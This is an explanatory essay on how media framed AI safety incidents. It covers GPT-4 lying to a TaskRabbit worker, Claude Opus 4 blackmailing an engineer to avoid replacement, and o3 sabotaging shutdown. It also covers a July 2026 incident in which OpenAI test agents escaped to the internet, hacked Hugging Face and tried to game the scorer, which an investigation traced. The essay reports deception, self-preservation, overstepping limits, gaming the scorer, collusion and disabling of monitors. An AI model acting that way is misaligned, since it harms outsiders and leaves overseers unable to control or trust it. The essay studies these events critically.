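OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, included an anecdote that soon became famous. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model could gather money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. It wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help with odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The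 testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal the truth and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

Vice reported in a headline that GPT-4 had hired an "unwitting" worker by pretending to be human. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later read the testers' fuller account and found much more human help than such reports suggested. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, which couldn't use a web browser. GPT-4 does seem to have come up with the lie itself. But the lie got far more attention than the testers' overall finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources.

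### Blackmail and a "survival drive"

The blackmail reports of May 2025 came from Anthropic's own safety report on Claude Opus 4. The testers had the model work as an assistant at an invented company. Emails showed that the company was about to replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values.

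Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to plead its case, for example by emailing the people in charge. The engineer and the affair were fictional, and nobody had tried to take the model offline, but TechCrunch wrote in its headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". TechCrunch did state in the article that the company was fictional.

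The result has some value despite the artificial setting. In a follow-up published a month later, Anthropic asked Claude to consider first whether it was in a test. Claude used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the view that the model was only playing along.

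Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a less theatrical test the same spring. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

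Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They told Google's Gemini that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer wordings on more models. Resistance usually fell, but some models continued to interfere. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again.

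In October 2025 the Guardian reported that AI models "may be developing their own 'survival drive'". Palisade had offered this as one possible explanation, alongside ambiguous instructions and the effects of training. The headline kept the "may" but left out that the models were working on maths problems. That detail matters because a model that developers have rewarded for finishing tasks, like the chess program in the goal-conflict argument, has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on survival.

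### What happened in July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said it had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the most the models could do.

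OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. As KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, put it, the models had orders to hack, but not "to leave the building". Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On 8 July an agent stuck on a hopeless task left a message asking for help where other agents could find it. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. They soon found a way to the internet, and between 10 and 13 July hundreds of agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

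Hugging Face noticed the intruders, locked them out and reported the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an "autonomous AI agent system" that had reached some internal datasets and login details. The company found no sign that the attacker had altered the public models. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were interfering with its research computers, and staff linked this to the Hugging Face attack the next day. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that by the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

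### Rogue, or by mistake?

The first headlines disagreed about what kind of event this was. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that OpenAI had described its models as having gone rogue. But the word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, and Sam Altman had called the event "a significant security incident". A day later, Claims Journal published *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). "By mistake" is fair to the company, which had not intended an attack, but wrong about the agents, many of which wrote during the attack that they were going beyond their task.

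Neither headline mentions the lowered safeguards, though Claims Journal explains them in its second paragraph. A reporter for Fortune (2026) printed out Hugging Face's 23-page account and compared it to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". The comparison is understandable, since the account described what the reporter called the first significant autonomous AI hack.

An Associated Press article of 26 July gives the best example of the film picture's influence. In it, Kellman and Bahr explain that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July 2026. In *Terminator 2*, the date people remember is the day the machines attack. By 22 July 2026, the break-in had been over for more than a week and the only recent event was OpenAI's announcement the day before, so the name marks the day people read the news.

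Kellman and Bahr write that James Cameron "did warn us" and that Skynet, once pure speculation, now "looks more like a forecast" of the incident. The incident also reminded them of the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use a lift, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door, and HAL reading the astronauts' lips. These are better comparisons than Skynet because in each, something cleverer than its keepers expected gets past a barrier, roughly as happened in July, and none involves a war between machines and humanity.

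Halfway through, under a subheading about Skynet coming "well, sort of", the reporters take back much of the opening. They write that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They doubt that Cameron was trying to warn anyone, since the idea reportedly came to him in a feverish dream. A forecast should get the main events right, and the main events in Skynet's story are self-awareness, nuclear war and the hunting of survivors.

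The article then turns to military AI, including the Israeli targeting software and General Selva's "Terminator conundrum". These are serious subjects, but they concern people using AI against other people. A targeting system that does what an army bought it for is not a failure of control, unlike an agent that leaves a test without permission. Kellman and Bahr group both under one film's name, along with the claim that July was a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of an existential threat. A break-in at a software company could support those researchers' argument about control, but it can't show that losing control would kill everyone.

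The reporters acknowledge some human responsibility. They write that the old films showed people pushing technology forward in search of money or power, and they complain about slow governments. But they don't mention that OpenAI had told its models to hack or that it had switched off safeguards for the test, both of which the company had disclosed five days earlier. Instead, they say that AI acted "in ways its creators did not anticipate". Their second paragraph even says that "OpenAI" broke out of the "test corral", naming the company rather than its models.

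Some readers got a version with fewer reservations. Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* reprinted a shortened text without the passage saying that Skynet is not at hand, though it kept a sentence near the end placing Skynet in "the fictional realm". The Malaysian newspaper The Star kept the original headline above Kellman and Bahr's article, but its title for social media left out the opening words, "For some, so-called".

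### What the agents were after

Outside investigators published their report on the agents' reasoning a month after the Associated Press article appeared. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff into OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but it could remove confidential information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

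About 1,200 agents used the forbidden message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. To find out why, the investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table shows how many gave each reason in the text they wrote while working out what to do. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
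|---|---|
| To learn about the program that would score the test, or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain login details or computers that might be useful | 66 |
| To explore, in case something turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned it the work | 25 |
| To reset the practice program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For around 60 of the 100, the main motive was to get information about the scoring, and for about 30 it was to get solutions or other agents' records. This differs slightly from OpenAI's account in July, which said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, because many had already decided by the time of the attack that their task had none.

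The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden codes by cheating. They concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had got the codes, so they set out to learn how to fool it. This was one reason hundreds of agents attacked another company. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and they could have got full marks by handing in the codes.

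Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they used AI agents to sort it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, which tended to be biased toward the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. What a model writes before acting may also not fully explain the action. Still, a figure of 97 out of 100 could be off by a good deal without changing the overall picture, and the transcripts quoted in the report repeatedly discuss scores and hardly mention people.

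Agents often recognised that the attack was wrong or outside their task. One noted that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but it carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another went on attacking but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to some data, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed. None of the agents alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered it.

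Contrary to the popular picture of machines fighting for their lives, some agents deliberately risked crashing their own runs, or ended them early, so that other agents could learn something about the scorer. One agent received permission for an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Most of these agents were short of time or thought they had already spoiled their score. In the goal-conflict argument, survival is only a means to a goal, so the argument can explain why an agent with nothing left to gain would give it up, but it doesn't by itself explain why an agent would do so for the sake of others. OpenAI had trained some of its agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it thinks that habit spread.

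### The six parts, checked against the incident

| Part of the film picture | In July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A body | No, only software |
| A will of its own | Partly: nobody ordered the attack, but it grew out of a task that people had set |
| Hostility to people | No sign of it |
| All machines on one side | Partly: about 700 agents worked together, while Hugging Face used AI to catch them |
| All humans on the other | No: American states are investigating or suing an American company |
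| Open war | No: the agents wanted information about a test |

The agents were less organised than an army. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and made rules for delaying or vetoing actions, but they also ignored each other's requests to pause, got in each other's way and at one point impersonated one another by accident. OpenAI remarks that the swarm was not "a perfectly coherent intelligence". Still, the investigators think the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have managed, even with much more time.

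The uprising picture came closest to being right when hundreds of copies of a language model organised a joint operation against their owner's intentions. People who make the common objection that a language model is only a program answering questions would not have expected this, and people who feared a superintelligence had mostly imagined one system with one plan.

### A warning about machines or about a company?

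OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, because AI agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of the three investigators went further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing in the subtitle that this warning "might be the last one we get".

There is a strong case that loss of control is no longer only science fiction. In the earlier incidents, researchers had set up the scenario, and the victim was fictional or lost only a few minutes solving a CAPTCHA. But the July 2026 incident was a failure of control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's agents got past barriers the company had built to hold them, pursued an aim it had not given them and harmed an outsider, and the company didn't know this had happened for days.

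It was also limited and temporary. Many of the leading agents stopped on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Nothing suggests they planned to stay free once the test was over. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could not ask whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, the question that matters most for predictions of catastrophe.

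Some security specialists were less impressed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the attacker's speed and independence were new but its techniques were not, and recommends familiar precautions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days and denies that they "make a rogue AI". He wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

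By OpenAI's own account, that system permitted a great deal, and people had made the decisions behind it:

- During training, the research model had learned to cheat in increasingly elaborate ways, and the training process had rewarded it for doing so.
- The test included tasks that no model had ever solved, without a good way for agents to give up. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
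- A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know how much this mattered.
- After that breakdown the company repaired the damage, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and on 7 July it approved a restart.

A warning that failed to reach the right manager is poor material for a film, but leaving it out turns the story into one about a machine that escaped and makes the company look like another surprised onlooker. Johnson and Verdicchio call this sociotechnical blindness, and the Associated Press article is a fair example of it.

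### California blames OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

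Bonta also disputed the film version of events. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling journalists, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", whereas the Associated Press had reported in July that the creators did not anticipate it. The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May give Bonta some support, but seeing agents swap messages is not the same as foreseeing an attack on another company, and he still has to prove his allegations.

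Coverage of the lawsuit was more careful with the word "rogue", which CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) put in quotation marks. The Iowa Attorney General's Office, which leads a group of states demanding answers from OpenAI, mixes the two ways of talking. It blames the company for managing a test badly and calls the AI a "tool", but it also says that OpenAI "unleashed" the model, a word more often used of monsters.

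OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The 2025 tests partly support his reply, since models from several companies resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail. But the reply also helps OpenAI, because treating misalignment as a problem all laboratories share makes one laboratory's decisions about whether and how to run a particular test look less important. The phrase "warning shot" for the world helps OpenAI in the same way, whatever the company intended by it.

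Bonta needs the loss-of-control argument, though. His complaint describes models that fail to follow instructions, cheat, conceal their misbehaviour from monitors and attack outsiders. It cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If these systems were ordinary tools that did only what people told them, the lack of safeguards would matter much less. California has to show that the systems were dangerous in order to show that the company was reckless, and the more foreseeable the danger was, the harder it is to dismiss the people who predicted it.

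A court can decide whether OpenAI should have prevented the break-in, but it is less suited to finding out why so many agents took part in an attack they recognised as wrong, and why none of them told anyone. Whatever the verdict, engineers will need to know both before the next test.
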